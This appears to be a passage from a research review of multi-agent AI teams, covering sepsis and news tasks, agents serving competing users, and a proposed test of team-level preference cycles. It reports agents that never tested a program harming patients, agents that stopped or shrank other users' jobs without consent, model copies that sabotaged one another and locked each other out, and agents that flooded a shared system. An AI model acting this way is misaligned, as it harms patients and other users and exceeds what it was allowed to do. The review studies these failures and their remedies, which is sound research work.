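The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. The budget pays for treating only 14, which would leave at least half the cases untreated.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the catch rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

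The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to do less about a problem because somebody else might deal with it. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to do each of these things, although a team had nine agents that could have run the test.

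Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours account statistically for 84% of it. On the news task they account for only 16%, which could be due to chance. The researchers randomly assigned runs to teams or single agents, but they couldn't assign the behaviours, so something else may have caused both the behaviours and the missed cases.

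### Remedies for teams

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
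| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |

The safety lead is a coder whom the manager makes responsible for the whole system's safety and allows to change anybody's code. The safety document, which the manager writes before dividing the work, sets out the requirements for the whole system. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although a lead alone made no clear difference on the news task. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, but it didn't lead them to test the sepsis program more often. In the consultancy, an independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 team's ethics score above the single agent's.

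Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. On that task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap, as one would expect if sharing responsibility among eight agents leaves no particular agent responsible.

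Human institutions appoint people to such positions too, with mixed results. When the Pentagon unified its nuclear plans, it put the commander of one of the rival forces in charge, and much of the excess remained. The safety lead in these experiments had no budget or reputation of its own to protect. An agent working for one department of a company might have both, or at least have instructions to protect the department's budget and reputation.

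### One agent for each user

The members of those teams all worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and have no built-in shared goal. They created 77 scenarios in four settings where users compete for a limited resource, and compared teams that had one agent per user against a single agent, the coordinator, that served every user. The figures below are for teams of Opus 5 agents that could send messages.

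| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Group meal or travel booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | – |

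With the computing budget, a smaller share of agents took part as teams grew. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents took over resources by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it.

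A low total doesn't prove that a team followed a dominated strategy, because some users might do better with their own agent than with a coordinator. But Paliskara and colleagues link the low scores of larger teams especially to money spent on jobs that never finished. If an unfinished job produces nothing, the money spent on it could have completed another user's job without leaving anyone worse off. These teams therefore appear to have missed the kind of sure gains that Soares expected intelligent traders to capture through side deals. They could send messages, but they had only one simulated night to reach an agreement.

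Being able to send messages didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could communicate only through shared records and the calendar succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for those that could also send messages. In at least 94% of the group booking runs, someone sent the special request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in at most 67% of runs.

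The best remedy differed between settings. On the computing budget, a lead told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. For group bookings, letting only a lead complete the order worked no better than rerunning the scenario. Preventing an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a rerun. In the clinic, stricter instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success from 71% to 95%, so much of its original shortfall probably came from what the agents thought they should do rather than an inability to coordinate.

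Agents with conflicting instructions can also do a lot of damage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of one model that each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies sabotaged one another's work, and in many runs one of them locked the others out. Some newer models were better at resolving the conflict, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In another experiment, agents competing for a shared system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. That traffic would have overwhelmed the system for anyone else who needed it, even though it did not come from a common goal.

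### Testing the preferences of a whole team

These experiments show that AI teams can have large effects without a shared goal, and that a team can behave worse than the same model does alone. They don't show that incoherent preferences caused the harm. The consultancy had a client who wanted profit, and its proposals consistently served that aim. An organisation that pursues profit and neglects its other obligations may have more single-goal coherence than an agent that balances profit against those obligations. The teams in Paliskara and colleagues' study had no such common aim, but the researchers measured what the teams achieved, not how they ranked possible outcomes. None of the three studies tested whether a team as a whole has preference cycles or preferential gaps.

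Researchers could find out by giving a whole team the forced-choice test that others have given to single models. Suppose a sepsis team has to choose between three finished programs, none of which treats anyone unnecessarily:

| Program | Cases missed, out of 28 | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | $1,410 |
| Y | 7 | $1,235 |
| Z | 14 | $990 |

In each run, the team would choose between X and Y, between Y and Z, and between Z and X. If its choices reliably formed a cycle, asking each member separately would show whether the cycle came from the members or, as in human committees, from the way the group combines their views. Making one program a few dollars cheaper, as a sweetening test, could reveal preferential gaps. Charging the team for each change of program would show whether its inconsistencies cost it money.

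The team should make all three choices in the same run. If the choices were made in separate runs, a different member might dominate each one, and the combined results could form a cycle even though every run was consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes this problem in single models and a statistical method for recovering the separate rankings.

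Two methods already treat a group as a whole. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose counting a group as one agent when people can predict its behaviour by assuming that its joint actions are rational and serve a goal. They used this idea to compare voting rules, and it could extend the test from a team's stated choices to its actions. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden total, and measured how far the members' behaviour predicted the group's next result jointly but not separately. This measure indicates how closely a team's members work together, but a well-coordinated team could still have cyclic preferences.

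The experiment would bear on the coherence argument only if it repeated these tests on teams that decide by unanimity, by majority or through a lead agent, and also measured how much each team achieves and how much harm it does. If teams with cyclic preferences achieved as much as consistent ones, that would be direct evidence that an AI system can be capable without having a utility function. If they also did as much harm, their incoherence would not make them safer.

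Nobody has done this, possibly because it would take so many tokens. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. Testing every pair from a list of ten programs 20 times in each order would require 1,800 decisions. At 46 million tokens each, one type of team would use about 83 billion tokens, though choosing between finished programs should take far fewer tokens than writing them.
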